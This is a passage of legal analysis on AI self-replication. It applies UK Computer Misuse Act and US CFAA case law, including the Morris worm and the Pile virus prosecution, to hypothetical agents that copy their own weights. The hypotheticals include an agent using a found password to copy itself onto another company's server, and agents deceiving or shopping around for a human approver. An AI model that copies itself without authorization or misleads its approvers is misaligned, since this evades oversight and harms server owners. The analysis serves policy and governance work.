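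Section 17(5) defines unauthorized access by two conditions, and the prosecution must prove both. The first is that the accused is not among those "entitled to control access of the kind in question". Someone with that entitlement needs nobody's consent, so a business owner who opens her own firm's payroll file commits no offence.

The second condition is that he does not have consent to that kind of access from anyone entitled to give it. *Computer (Mis)use and the Law* (Wilson, 2019), a doctoral thesis critical of the Act, gives an example of how strict the consent requirement is. A company forbids its staff to use one another's computers. One employee gives a colleague her password so that he can print documents while she is away. If the colleague knows the rule, he commits a crime when he presses the first key of the password, because only the company could give him permission.

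Section 17(8) has a similar definition for unauthorized *acts*, which matter for other offences in the statute, such as impairing a computer. An act is unauthorized unless the person who does or causes it either has responsibility for the computer and may decide whether the act is allowed, or has consent from such a person. Parliament enacted this wording in a 2006 statute to replace a version that covered only "modification" of a computer's contents. The new version also provides that "act" includes "a series of acts", which is useful when a program does the same thing thousands of times.

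Under section 17(5), permission must come from whoever has rights over the program or data, while under section 17(8) it must come from whoever has responsibility for the machine. In an ordinary office, the employer has both. With AI systems they are often different people, because a developer may control a model's weights while a cloud provider owns the servers. In FOUND PASSWORD, the agent's developer might be happy for the weights to spread, but the company whose server receives the copy has not consented. A clause that requires only "human approval" doesn't specify whether the human must have rights over the weights, responsibility for the machine, or both.

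### Copying weights may already be a crime

Under section 17(2) of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person secures access to a program or data by altering or erasing it, using it, having it output (on a screen, for instance), or copying or moving it to another storage medium or to a different location in the same one.

A model's weights are data held in a computer. An employee therefore probably commits the section 1 offence if she copies them from her employer's server to a private drive, knowing that nobody entitled to permit this has done so. She need not run the copy or give it to anyone. The British statute is ahead of the AI proposals in this respect, since it already requires consent for copying.

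Copying within a single machine also counts. In the first prosecution under the Act to reach trial, Sean Cropp had typed discount codes he remembered from an old job into a shop's unattended sales system and got 70% off. As Wilson recounts, the trial judge thought the offence required using one computer against another. The Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that "any computer" includes the one the offender is using.

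Copying is also a separate kind of access from use, so consent to run a model does not automatically include consent to copy it. However, running a model normally requires loading its weights from disk into memory, which on a literal reading is copying them to another storage medium. Permission to run the model presumably covers that step, but would not obviously cover sending the weights to a second server.

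An extradition case, the High Court's *Szilard Bellencs v Hungary* (2023), limits how far this argument goes. A Hungarian court had convicted Bellencs of, among other things, putting copyrighted programs on his own laptop for private use without paying. Britain could extradite him for this only if it would also have been a crime in Britain. His lawyer accepted that copying or using the programs amounted to securing access, and that the offence could be committed on one's own computer. The dispute was over whether consent had to come from the copyright owner or could come from someone who had lawfully bought the programs, such as a friend who let Bellencs copy them.

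Mrs Justice Heather Williams found the statute unclear on this. Nobody had shown her a case or commentary that applied section 1 to breach of copyright, and she thought applying it that way would greatly extend the offence. She ruled that Hungary had not proved its point, but left open whether a copyright owner could sometimes be the person entitled to control access.

For AI, this distinguishes stolen weights from published ones. An insider who takes a developer's secret weights has no consent from anyone. Someone who downloads a freely available model and makes more copies than its licence allows is closer to Bellencs, and those copies may not be unauthorized even if the developer objects. The definition refers to what a "person" does, so it does not directly cover an AI system that copies itself.

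### *Bignell* and *Allison*

The phrase "entitled to control access" caused trouble within a few years. The facts of *DPP v Bignell* (1997) are close to those of *Van Buren*. A husband and wife, both officers in London's Metropolitan Police, asked the operators of the Police National Computer to look up the registrations of two cars. According to Wilson, the cars belonged to the new partner of the husband's former wife. The officers' commissioner had ruled that the database was for police purposes only, and the request involved giving a false reason code.

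The court held that the officers had committed no offence under section 1. *Access to police computer was authorised* (O'Hanlon, 1997) reports Mr Justice Astill's reasoning. He began with the statute's purpose, which both sides agreed was to punish people who break into computers. A separate data protection statute covered the misuse of data. He then read "access of the kind in question" to mean the four kinds listed in section 17(2). The officers were authorised to use data and to have it output, which are two of those kinds, so their access was authorised even though their purpose was improper. He added that even if only the commissioner could control access, the commissioner's general consent protected them. They could still be disciplined internally and prosecuted under the data protection statute.

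The US Supreme Court reached almost the same result 24 years later, partly for the same reason. But in Britain the result lasted only two years.

In 1999 the House of Lords, then the highest court, considered the extradition of a man named Allison to the United States. According to the Society for Computers and Law (SCL) report *RE Allison* (1999), a credit analyst at American Express in Florida was authorized to view the accounts of customers who owed money. Her login also gave her access to accounts that nobody had assigned to her. She allegedly opened some of those and passed the details to accomplices, who forged credit cards and obtained large sums. Wilson puts the number of accounts outside her duties at 189. The lower courts had followed *Bignell* and decided that she had authority over that kind of data, so there was no unauthorized access for Allison to have conspired in.

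The Lords reversed this. Lord Hobhouse said that "control" here "clearly means authorise and forbid", in a passage that the High Court quoted in Bellencs's case. The word does not refer to the physical ability to operate the computer. The analyst could open the 189 accounts, but she had no right to decide who might open them, so she did not control access to them. She also lacked consent, because her employer had agreed only to her opening the accounts assigned to her, and the Lords rejected the idea that permission for one piece of data extends to other data of the same kind.

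After *Allison*, a court has to check that the consent covers the particular data and the particular kind of access. Permission to read one file does not cover a second file, and permission to read a file does not necessarily cover copying it. The British definition therefore differs sharply from the barrier reading, because a working login does not settle whether a person's access is authorized.

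The Lords rejected the interpretation of section 17(5) in *Bignell* but said that the result was "probably right", because the two officers might only have asked operators to use the computer for them. The operators had authority to answer requests made in the proper form, and they had received such requests. On that view, nobody had exceeded their authority, so there was no offence.

In *The Computer Misuse Act 1990*, MacEwan (2008) finds this unconvincing. He considers the operators innocent agents because they didn't know the real reason for the requests. English criminal law can treat someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime as having committed it himself. MacEwan also thinks the officers lacked authority, and quotes an analogy from the criminal lawyer J.C. Smith: a guest allowed into your study to read your books has no permission to drink your sherry. On MacEwan's reading,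 *Allison* supports convicting an officer who searches the database himself for private reasons, but not one who tricks a colleague into searching it, and he sees no good reason for the difference.

His criticism seems right, but the result in *Bignell* still has some official support. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, *Computer Misuse Act*, treats the Lords as having confirmed the outcome. The safest conclusion is that the result stands on the case's unusual facts, but the reasoning is no longer good law. Nathan Van Buren ran the search himself, so he would probably have had a weaker defence under English law than he had at the US Supreme Court.

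The remaining point from *Bignell* matters for AI copying because an AI agent can also give a human approver false reasons. Suppose an agent tells a manager that it needs ten copies for a test, the manager approves, and the agent uses them for something else. The copies were approved if only the approver's decision counts, as with the police operators, but not if a lie invalidates the approval. The clauses from Beijing and the *Global Call* don't specify which rule applies, and an AI system that could persuade people to approve its requests could easily satisfy the first.

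### Company policy as the limit of consent

If consent can be limited to particular data, an employer can set those limits in a policy, and breaking the policy can become a crime. Wilson mainly objects to *Allison* because it allows this. The Lords may have wanted to bring computer misuse into line with burglary, where a visitor who exceeds his permission can become a trespasser. But Wilson thinks the test can be read as presuming that an employee has no permission to access any given record unless her duties provide it.

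*Ellis v DPP* (2001) shows that even minor conduct can be an offence under section 1. A former student was allowed to use the public computers in a university library. He also used computers reserved for staff and current students, when somebody had left them logged in, but only to browse the internet. The university had put up signs, and administrators had warned him personally. He compared his conduct to picking up a discarded newspaper, but the court upheld three convictions.

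Ellis did not bypass a password, since the previous user had already entered it. An American court applying the barrier reading might well have acquitted him. Unlike the barrier reading, the British definition also covers an agent that uses an unprotected machine, because an owner who forgets to lock a machine has not consented to strangers using it.

The Crown Prosecution Service has tried to keep the offence within reasonable bounds. It takes *Allison* to mean that an employee is guilty only if the employer "clearly defined the limits" of her authority, and it tells prosecutors to look at the employment contract, spoken advice and office practice.

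American and British courts would therefore probably decide PRIVATE USE differently. After *Van Buren*, the engineer's best argument in the United States is that her account could start copies and that her purpose didn't matter. In Britain, the prosecution would reply that her employer had consented to test copies, which these were not. *Allison* doesn't quite settle this, since the American Express analyst opened the wrong accounts, whereas the engineer makes permitted copies of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose. But if her employer had stated the limit clearly, the prosecution would have a strong argument that she lacked consent.

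### *Lennon* and implied consent

Most consent to the use of computers is unstated. People don't ask permission before sending an email, because a company that runs a mail server implicitly consents to receiving it. *DPP v Lennon* concerned how far that consent extends when a program sends the emails.

David Lennon was 16 when Domestic and General dismissed him in December 2003, after three months' work. The following month he downloaded a "mail-bombing" program called Avalanche and set it to "mail until stopped", so it would keep emailing the company until someone stopped it manually. Most of the emails appeared to come from the human resources manager, Betty Rhodes, and each listed other employees who would receive copies. The last one contained the words "it won't stop". Staff who came in on the Monday eventually stopped the program.

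The High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006) first reports an estimate that the company's servers received about 5 million emails, and later refers to the "half million" that Lennon sent. The copies to other employees might explain the difference, but the judges don't say so.

Prosecutors charged Lennon under the original section 3, alleging that each email made an unauthorized modification by adding data to the servers. His lawyers disputed only whether the modifications were unauthorized. They argued that the servers existed to receive email, so the company had consented to each message and therefore to all of them. The trial judge dismissed the case, and the prosecution appealed.

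Mr Justice Jack agreed that the owner of a mail server ordinarily consents to receiving emails, and that a court can infer this from the owner's conduct. He compared the owner to a householder, who lets the public walk up the path to the front door for legitimate reasons but does not consent to a burglar on the path, or to "having his letter box choked with rubbish". He declined to define the limits of the consent, but held that it did not cover emails sent to disrupt the system rather than to communicate with its owner.

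He then offered a simple test, which is to imagine that the sender had asked first. If Lennon had telephoned Rhodes for permission to email her about his dismissal, she would have wondered why he bothered to ask. If he had asked to send half a million emails, he would have got "a quite different answer".

Lennon's lawyer also argued that if the first email was authorized and the half-millionth was not, there had to be a number at which consent ended. If nobody could say what it was, the law was too uncertain to punish anyone, contrary to the European Convention on Human Rights. The judge held that Lennon's conduct had to be considered as a whole, not email by email. Lennon had meant to cause disruption from the beginning and had started everything with a single action, so every email was unauthorized, including the first.

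Lord Justice Keene agreed with the result but put more weight on quantity and speed. In his view, an owner who doesn't filter incoming mail may have consented to messages that are merely unwanted, but leaving a server open does not imply consent to so many emails, arriving so fast, that they are likely to overwhelm it.

The difference between the two judges' reasons would matter in a case where nobody meant any harm. Suppose a faulty newsletter program sends a company a million copies of the same message. Jack's main reason wouldn't apply, because the sender's purpose is innocent, but Keene's would, because the server is just as overwhelmed. Accidental overload is likely to be the more common problem with AI copying, where a harmless instruction may produce far more copies than anyone expected.

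*Lennon* also involved deception. Jack held that the company had given no implied consent to malicious emails falsely bearing its own manager's name, although he thought a joke sent under someone else's name might be different. This is hard to reconcile with *Bignell*, where a false reason code did not invalidate the operators' authority. One possible distinction is that the police operators actually decided to run each search, whereas in *Lennon* the court had to infer what the company would have accepted.

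The judges decided only that there was a case to answer. MacEwan reports that Lennon then pleaded guilty, so no court decided whether he knew his emails were unauthorized. Parliament later amended section 3, making it clearer that the offence covers such floods of traffic. But Ormerod and Laird note that the amendment does not deal with arguments based on consent, so *Lennon* remains the main guide to them.

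### Does one approval cover 400 copies?

LOAD, in which a cloud service's scaling setting starts 400 copies, raises the same problem with a well-meaning operator. No human approved copy 237, or even knew about it. Applying the British definition means finding out who was entitled to decide, what they approved, and whether that approval covers all 400 copies.

Entitlement depends mostly on contracts. The developer controls the weights, and the cloud provider is responsible for the machines. The company that runs the service presumably has agreements with both that let it make copies. Within the company, whoever has authority over how the service runs can decide whether to allow copying. *Allison* suggests that a junior employee who chose the setting without that authority would not be entitled to do so just because she had a powerful account. But if her managers knew about the setting and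 paid the bills for months, a court could easily infer that they had consented.

The company approved identical copies of one model, on machines it rents, to meet customer demand. Under *Allison*, this consent should not extend to copies of a different model or copies on someone else's servers, even if the same software could make them.

*Lennon* helps the company on the number of copies. The reasoning that counted against Lennon was that a court should consider a series as a whole and look at the single action that began it. Here, that means nobody has to find 400 separate consents, because the copies all followed from one setting that one person chose for a legitimate purpose. If somebody had asked the company whether the service could add copies as customers arrived, it would have said yes.

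The company might have hesitated if it had been asked about 400 copies. A company that expected and budgeted for 40 could give "a quite different answer" if it learned that it would pay for ten times as many. The test works well at the extremes, where the answer is obvious, but much less well in between. It also depends on what somebody would have said, which a company can describe in its own favour after something has gone wrong.

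These variations show how the details of the setting change the result. The last column assumes that the rule requires "explicit" human approval, as the Beijing and *Global Call* clauses do.

| How the 400 copies came about | British definition | "Explicit" approval |
|---|---|---|
| A manager set a maximum of 500, and customers arrived | Consent covers all 400 | Approved |
| A manager switched scaling on without setting a maximum, and customers arrived | Consent probably covers all 400 | Approved if a general rule is explicit enough |
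| Scaling was on by default and nobody looked at the setting, but customers arrived | Implied consent is likely | Not approved |
| A manager set a maximum of 500, but a fault made the copies send requests to one another, which created false demand | Consent is doubtful, since the manager would have said no | Arguably approved, since 400 is within the stated limit |

Even where consent is missing, the manager in the last row would not commit an offence under the CMA, because she did not know that anything unauthorized was happening. The copies could still breach a licence or treaty whose approval clause applied regardless of what she knew.

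### What the word "explicit" changes

The British definition requires only "consent", and *Lennon* shows that consent can be implied. The word "explicit" in a ban on self-replication rules out implied consent. A developer could not defend a copy by arguing that any sensible person would have agreed to it, because someone must have expressly agreed.

This makes the most difference in OVERNIGHT TASK, where the user told the agent to finish by morning and said nothing about copies. Under the test from *Lennon*, a court would ask how the user would have answered if the agent had requested permission to start 20 copies on the user's rented servers. The user would probably have said yes if the job was urgent and the extra cost was small, in which case the copies are authorized, but probably no if the bill came to thousands of pounds. Under an explicit approval clause, the copies are unauthorized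 whatever they cost, because an instruction to meet a deadline does not explicitly approve copying.

There is a good argument for that strictness. Most people know email well enough to guess how Betty Rhodes would have replied. But few have a settled idea of how many copies of itself an AI system may reasonably make, so a court would have little ordinary practice from which to infer consent. Explicit approval also leaves a record that an investigator can check without reconstructing what somebody would have wanted. And an agent that had to guess whether its user would agree could guess wrong, or guess yes because that suited its goals.

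The drawback is that harmless copying becomes a breach. In the third row of the table, the service does what everyone wants but violates the rule because nobody opened a settings page to approve the copying. Companies would respond by getting approval for everything in advance, probably through a sentence that customers accept without reading. "The user approves all copying needed to provide the service" is explicit, but the user learns almost nothing from it about how many copies there will be or where they will run.

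Requiring approval to be "explicit" limits how a person can give it but not how much it can cover. The owner in WILLING OWNER, who approves unlimited copying on his machines, has given explicit approval. Explicit words can even cover more than implied consent would. In the faulty scaling system, the stated maximum of 500 arguably approves copies that the manager would have refused if asked. A drafter could avoid that result by requiring the approval to state the model, the machines, the maximum number of copies and the purpose, and by providing that copies made for any other reason are unapproved. *Allison* suggests that British courts would enforce limits that specific.

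## Programs that copy themselves: the Morris worm and the virus statutes

In November 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself onto thousands of other people's computers. Courts and legislatures have since had decades of experience with software that copies itself without approval, though that software was much simpler than an AI agent.

### Robert Morris's worm

Robert Tappan Morris had just started a doctorate in computer science at Cornell University. Cornell gave him an account with "explicit authorization" to use its computers, according to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991). In October 1988 he began writing a worm, a program that travels between computers across a network. He wanted to show how weak network security was.

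The worm could enter a computer in four ways. It could exploit an error in SENDMAIL, a program that transfers email, or an error in "finger", a program for looking up a computer's users. It could use "trusted hosts", a feature that gives someone with privileges on one machine the same privileges on another without a password. It could also guess passwords.

Morris did not want the worm to overload anyone's computer, partly because a slow machine would give it away. He therefore had it check whether each computer already held a copy, and move on if the computer reported that it did. But other programmers could have protected their machines by making them falsely report a copy. To get around this, Morris made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported having one.

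At one extra copy for every seven "yes" answers, a machine that already held one copy and answered "yes" 70 times would end up running eleven. After 700 answers it would run 101. Shutting a computer down killed the worm, and Morris expected that to happen every week or two, so the buildup depended on how often other copies queried the machine between shutdowns. He greatly underestimated how often they would. The extra copies presumably made things worse, because each of them also looked for machines to query.

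Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT to disguise where it came from, and soon saw that it was spreading much faster than he had planned. He and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. This is a discouraging precedent for withdrawn approval, since the person who started the copying wanted it to stop, and the copying delayed the instructions for killing the worm.

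By the court's figures, universities, military sites and medical research centres each spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with the worm. *It's Virus Season Again, Has Your Computer Been Vaccinated?* (1994), a law review survey, puts the total damage at about $100 million across more than 6,000 computers. That is nearly $17,000 per computer, which seems high compared with the court's figures for whole sites. A jury convicted Morris, and the trial judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction, and the Supreme Court declined to review it.

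### No authority on the next machine

Morris broke a provision that Congress has since rewritten. It applied to anyone who intentionally accessed a "federal interest computer" without authorization and thereby damaged information or kept authorized users out, causing a loss of at least $1,000. It did not cover people who merely exceeded their authorized access, so Morris argued that this was all he had done. He was allowed to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and could therefore send mail to other machines on the network and look up their users.

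The court replied that Morris had not used the mail and lookup programs "in any way related to their intended function". Instead of sending mail or looking anyone up, he had used errors he found in both programs to get into other computers.

The appeals court also agreed with the trial judge that Morris had designed the worm to spread to computers where he had no account and no authority, "express or implied", to release it. Inserting it into the first computer might only have exceeded his authorized access. The worm's password guessing was further evidence that he had accessed other computers without authorization.

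Morris's best evidence in his defence was a Senate report that said the offence was aimed at "outsiders" who lacked permission to use any federal interest computer. He had permission to use several. The court answered with an example from the same report, in which a Labor Department employee uses the department's computers to break into one at the FBI. She can be prosecuted even though she is an insider at Labor. Permission to use one computer therefore does not extend to the others it can reach.

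The trial judge had not defined "authorization" for the jury, and the Second Circuit agreed that he did not need to, because it was a common word with no "technical or ambiguous meaning". The word was less clear than the court thought, and American judges went on to argue about it for a long time.

The intended-function test requires neither a password nor a written policy, so it avoids part of the later dispute over barriers and rules. It works for copying that exploits a flaw, but is much weaker when the copying uses a normal feature too often. It would not have covered David Lennon, who used his former employer's mail server for its intended purpose half a million times. It also would not cover the agent in OVERNIGHT TASK if that agent started its 20 copies through the cloud provider's ordinary controls.

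Whether Morris had authority on the machines he reached is a more useful test for AI copying, because the method of entry matters less. The test covers the trusted hosts feature, which let the worm enter a second computer without a password. But the trial judge was describing machines where Morris had neither an account nor authority to release the worm. That does not settle the case of someone who has an account on the second machine but no permission to put a self-copying program there.

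### Intending the entry but not the damage

Morris had tried to keep the worm from disrupting anything, and argued that the government had to prove he intended the disruption. The statute used "intentionally" only once, before "accesses", and a comma separated the phrase about access from the phrase about damage. The government argued that the comma limited "intentionally" to access. The court did not find the comma decisive and turned to the history of the provision.

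The 1984 version required a person both to access a computer "knowingly" and to cause the harm "knowingly". In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and did not repeat it before the part about damage. According to the Senate report, the stricter word would protect people who accidentally opened somebody else's files, which is a concern about access. Morris had support in the same report, which described the offence as aimed at people who intentionally damage data, and in a House report that called it "malicious damage". The court found the change in wording more persuasive.

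Morris was guilty because he meant to enter the computers, and his precautions against overloading them were no defence. If an operator deliberately started one unapproved copy and a faulty limit let it become a thousand, an approval clause written the same way would punish the operator for the consequences of all thousand.

### Damage without authorization

Congress later split the offence into three, which now stand in section 1030(a)(5) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18, § 1030*.

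| Provision | What the person does | Mental element for the damage | Usual maximum for a first offence with serious effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causes the transmission of a program, code or command, which causes damage "without authorization" | Intention | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and causes damage | Recklessness | 5 years |
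| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and causes damage and loss | None | 1 year |

Morris would probably face (B) or (C) today, since he didn't intend the crashes. Damage to ten or more computers within a year is one of the serious effects that raise the maximum sentence under (A) and (B), and a self-copying program can pass that threshold in minutes.

Under (A), the person must lack permission to cause the damage, but may still have had every right to use the computer. Judge Gregg Costa explained the difference for the Fifth Circuit in *United States of America v. Michael Thomas* (2017). Michael Thomas managed computer systems at ClickMotive, a web hosting company, and had full access to its network. Angry that the company had fired a friend, he spent a weekend deleting over 600 files, disabling backups and diverting executives' email, and then resigned.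 Repairs cost more than $130,000.

Thomas argued that none of the damage he caused was without authorization, because his job sometimes required him to delete files and take systems offline. The court disagreed, holding that the offence applies when a person had no permission for "that particular act of damage". ClickMotive had no specific policy on deleting backups, but the court said that the "expected norms of intended use", a test close to the one in *Morris*, could help to show what Thomas was allowed to do.

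This part of the American statute therefore resembles the British approach in *Allison*, where permission for one thing did not cover another. Costa's ruling came before *Van Buren* but probably survives it, because *Van Buren* interpreted the access provisions, and Costa explained at length why those work differently. The engineer in PRIVATE USE could have a valid account and still violate (A) if she started copies to crowd out her employer's customers. If she only wanted the spare capacity, a prosecutor would struggle to show that she intended damage.

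Whether an extra copy counts as damage is also uncertain. The statute defines damage as any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. Copies that slow a server until it stops responding clearly meet that definition. For a copy that runs quietly in the background, the answer may depend on the court. Costa's opinion cites one trial court that required some loss of completeness or usability, and another that thought it enough if the system had acquired "an unwanted characteristic". A stranger's AI model running on the system would presumably meet the second test.

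### California's "computer contaminant"

By 1994, 48 American states had computer crime laws. California's is especially relevant because it defines a forbidden type of program partly by the absence of permission. Under *Section 502* of the California Penal Code (2024), a "computer contaminant" is a set of computer instructions designed to change, damage, record or transmit information in a computer without the information owner's permission. The definition gives viruses and worms as examples and describes them as "self-replicating or self-propagating". It is much older than AI agents, since the California Legislature's *AB 22* (2009) already contained it.

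Anyone who knowingly introduces a contaminant into a computer commits an offence. A first violation that causes no injury carries a maximum of a year in county jail and a $5,000 fine. Most of the neighbouring offences apply only to acts done "without permission", but this one omits those words. Permission matters only through the definition of a contaminant, which depends on what the program was designed to do.

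Ordinary software that copies itself with the owner's agreement, such as an automatic updater, is therefore not a contaminant. But a worm may still be one even when the computer's owner agrees to it. Read literally, the offence could apply to a hobbyist who releases a worm on her own machine. An employee would have a defence if releasing the worm was reasonably necessary for her work, because the section exempts such acts.

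AI systems fit the definition awkwardly. A model's weights are numbers, and it is debatable whether they are "computer instructions". Developers also don't normally design a general-purpose model to spread without permission, even if it turns out to be capable of that. The definition fits the harness around the model better. A harness written to direct any model to break into servers and install itself would look very much like a worm. A prosecutor would find FOUND PASSWORD harder to prove if the harness was ordinary and the agent came up with the copying by itself.

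The permission must also come from the owner of the *information*, who may not be the owner of the machine. If an agent's weights spread to another company's server and the owner of the weights did not mind, the prosecution would have to rely on information belonging to that company, such as files or settings that the new copy changed.

### Section 3 and the case of Christopher Pile

The British Parliament discussed viruses before it passed the Computer Misuse Act (CMA). In October 1989, a member asked about making hacking, "including the laying of viruses", a crime. The minister, John Patten, answered that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended new offences of unauthorised access and unauthorised modification (Hansard, 1989). The modification offence became section 3 of the CMA.

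As first passed, section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applied to anyone who modified a computer's contents, knowing that the modification was unauthorised and intending to impair a computer, its programs or its data, or to hinder access to them. Three details suited the section to self-copying programs. Adding any program or data to a computer counted as a modification, anyone whose act contributed to a modification counted as having caused it, and the offender did not need to have a particular computer in mind. Someone who uploaded one infected file could therefore be responsible for a copy that reached, many steps later, a computer they had never heard of.

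Prosecutors used the section against Christopher Pile, an unemployed programmer from Plymouth who called himself the Black Baron. He had written two viruses, Pathogen and Queeg, and a tool called SMEG that made viruses harder to detect. He spread the viruses by uploading infected programs to bulletin boards, dial-up services where people downloaded software. Bates (1996), the prosecution's expert witness, describes the investigation in *Regina v Christopher Pile*. Police found a newly installed telephone extension in Pile's bedroom but no modern computer. They found his machine at another address, with a disk holding the source code of several viruses in an encrypted file named MOUSE.DAT. Pile eventually gave them the password.

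Each copy of the viruses stored a generation number, which increased as the infection continued. Bates analysed over sixty specimens and found one, from a college in Nottinghamshire, that had reached generation 27. The viruses would release their destructive payload at generation 31. A counter like this would help anyone enforcing an approval clause, because it shows how far a copy is from the one that somebody released or approved.

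Pile pleaded guilty to five charges of unauthorised access, five of unauthorised modification and one of incitement. For nine of the ten access and modification charges, the prosecution could show that he had uploaded the file that the victim downloaded. It could not show this for the tenth, which concerned the software publisher Microprose, because Microprose had caught Pathogen from a source unconnected with any bulletin board Pile was known to have used. Bates concluded that prosecutors need only identify the virus, not trace its route from writer to victim. The statute's wording on contributing acts supports him, but because Pile pleaded guilty, no court had to decide the point.

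In November 1995 the judge, Jeremy Griggs, sentenced Pile to six months in prison for the ten charges and another twelve for incitement, because he had distributed his tool SMEG to other virus writers. Griggs considered the incitement Pile's most serious crime, since others could go on using the tool indefinitely. *'Mad boffin' jailed over computer virus havoc* (Victor, 1995) reports that he compared its release to opening Pandora's box. By the same logic, publishing a tool that helps any model copy itself onto other people's machines could be worse than making one copy. Section 3A of the current Act covers supplying such tools more directly, by making it an offence to supply a program intending it to be used for computer misuse, or believing that it is likely to be.

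Parliament has since replaced section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* with a broader version. It covers any unauthorised act in relation to a computer, and recklessness about impairing a computer is enough. The maximum sentence has risen from five years to ten. Someone in Morris's position, who knew that too many copies would crash a machine and took the risk, could be guilty under the new version even if he hoped nothing would go wrong. A separate offence, added in 2015, covers unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. It carries up to 14 years, or life in the gravest cases.

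### Permission to run and permission to spread

The people who downloaded Pile's infected files had agreed to run a program, but not to let it copy a virus onto their computers. Morris had permission to run programs at Cornell, but Cornell could not have given him permission to put a worm on a computer at a military base.

Whoever is in charge of a machine can give permission to run a program on it, but a program that spreads needs separate permission from whoever is in charge of each machine it reaches. The AI clauses from Beijing and the *Global Call* don't make this distinction, so a developer's written approval would arguably satisfy either clause, even for copies that reached a stranger's server.

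In FOUND PASSWORD, the user had permission to run the agent only on the first machine. The intended-function test does not help much, because the other company's login system did what its designers intended when it accepted a correct password. But neither the user nor the developer had any authority on that company's server, and under *Morris* that is enough to make the access unauthorized, even though the agent found the password rather than guessing it as the worm did.

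The virus laws ask for more than missing permission, however, and all of them punish people, not software.

| Law | Was permission missing in FOUND PASSWORD? | What else must a prosecutor prove? |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA provision used against Morris | Yes | A person intended the entry, and it caused damage or kept users out, with a loss of at least $1,000 |
| CFAA section 1030(a)(5)(A) today | Yes, for any damage the copy did | A person knowingly caused the transmission and intended the damage |
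| California's contaminant offence | Only if somebody designed the software to act without the owner's permission | A person knowingly introduced it |
| CMA section 3 today | Yes | A person knew the act was unauthorised, and intended or was reckless about impairing a computer, program or data |

A copy that sat on the company's server using a little spare capacity might therefore fall outside both section 1030(a)(5)(A) and section 3. The basic access offences would fit better, as would a simpler part of California's section 502, which forbids knowingly using somebody's computer services without permission.

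### Copying on one's own machines

If Morris had owned all 6,000 computers, he could have crashed them with his worm without committing any of these offences, except perhaps California's on its most literal reading. British and American law both let an owner authorize access and damage to his own machines.

Rented machines are only slightly more complicated, because a cloud provider normally lets its customers run many copies of the same program. So none of the virus laws would apply to the 20 copies in OVERNIGHT TASK unless the agent broke the provider's limits or interfered with other customers. The chain of copies that Palisade's agents made across four countries was presumably lawful too, because the researchers had set up the servers as targets.

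Owning a computer doesn't give someone the right to copy a model onto it. An employee who takes her employer's secret weights home has copied data without permission. Section 502 separately forbids this, and it is probably also an offence under section 1 of the CMA. But an operator with a freely downloadable model and a warehouse of their own computers doesn't need anyone else's permission.

An approval clause would add most to existing law in cases like WILLING OWNER, where the computer's owner consents to the copying. The worm and virus statutes protect people from having programs forced onto their computers. They were not written to limit how many copies of a program exist, so they do not prohibit a million copies of a dangerous system in a data centre whose owner wants them there. The Beijing clause does not exempt such copies, but the owner's approval would probably satisfy it.

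## Whose permission counts, and who acts, when software does the work

In WILLING OWNER, the man who approves the copying also owns the machines, so nobody else there can object. Most agents' work involves more parties. A user sets the task, a developer supplies the model, and the work may happen on another company's servers. When one party allows what another has forbidden, a court has to decide whose permission the act needed. It also has to decide whose act it was, since it can't put the agent on trial.

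American courts argued about permission for years but rarely questioned who had acted. In August 2026, a federal appeals court decided a case about an AI agent almost entirely on that question.

### A borrowed password

David Nosal won the 2012 appeal about colleagues who had searched Korn/Ferry's database while they had valid logins, but he still faced charges over later downloads. Two of his associates had left the firm, which cancelled their access. They then borrowed the password of Nosal's former assistant, who had stayed on at his request, to keep downloading contact details. A jury convicted Nosal, and in July 2016 the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions 2–1 in a ruling known as *Nosal II*.

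Judge Margaret McKeown, writing for the majority, thought it made no difference that the assistant had agreed to all of this and that her own login was valid. A clear revocation, McKeown wrote, "closes both the front door and the back door". The database belonged to Korn/Ferry, and the assistant had no authority to give access to people whose access the firm had revoked.

Judge Stephen Reinhardt, dissenting, would have treated access as authorized if either the system's owner or a legitimate account holder permitted it. Otherwise, he feared, ordinary people who share passwords against a company's rules could become criminals.

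The AI clauses from Beijing and the *Global Call* accept approval from any human, which puts them closer to Reinhardt's view than to McKeown's. If an operations manager refused an agent's request to copy itself, the agent could ask an intern, and the intern's approval would satisfy the clauses. Under McKeown's majority opinion, the refusal would stand until somebody with enough authority reversed it.

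### Permission from the users and from Facebook

A week after *Nosal II*, the same court decided *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power ran a website where people could see their accounts on several social networks in one place. In December 2008 it launched a promotion in which users let Power use their accounts to send invitations to their Facebook friends. Facebook demanded in writing that Power stop, and blocked the IP address it was using. Power switched to other addresses and continued.

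Power's users had consented, and the court accepted that Power could at first have thought their consent was enough. After Facebook's letter, Power needed authorization "both from individual Facebook users" and from Facebook, according to the ruling as quoted in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026). The users controlled their own data and pages, but Facebook stored them on its servers. The court compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to collect jewellery from a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can turn him away even though his friend gave him permission to open the box.

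For AI copying, this suggests that everyone with a separate right to refuse a copy must agree to it. If one person controls the weights and another is responsible for the machine, both must agree, and either can end the arrangement.

The court said that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself to make access unauthorized. Getting around a blocked internet address is not enough either, because the blocked person might not know about the block or might think it was aimed at someone else using the same address. Power lost because it had received the letter and evidently understood it.

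### Kerr's agency test

Neither ruling explains when access with a borrowed password is acceptable in the first place. Suppose a woman in hospital gives her son her bank password so that he can pay the electricity bill. The bank doesn't know about the son, so it has neither admitted nor banned him.

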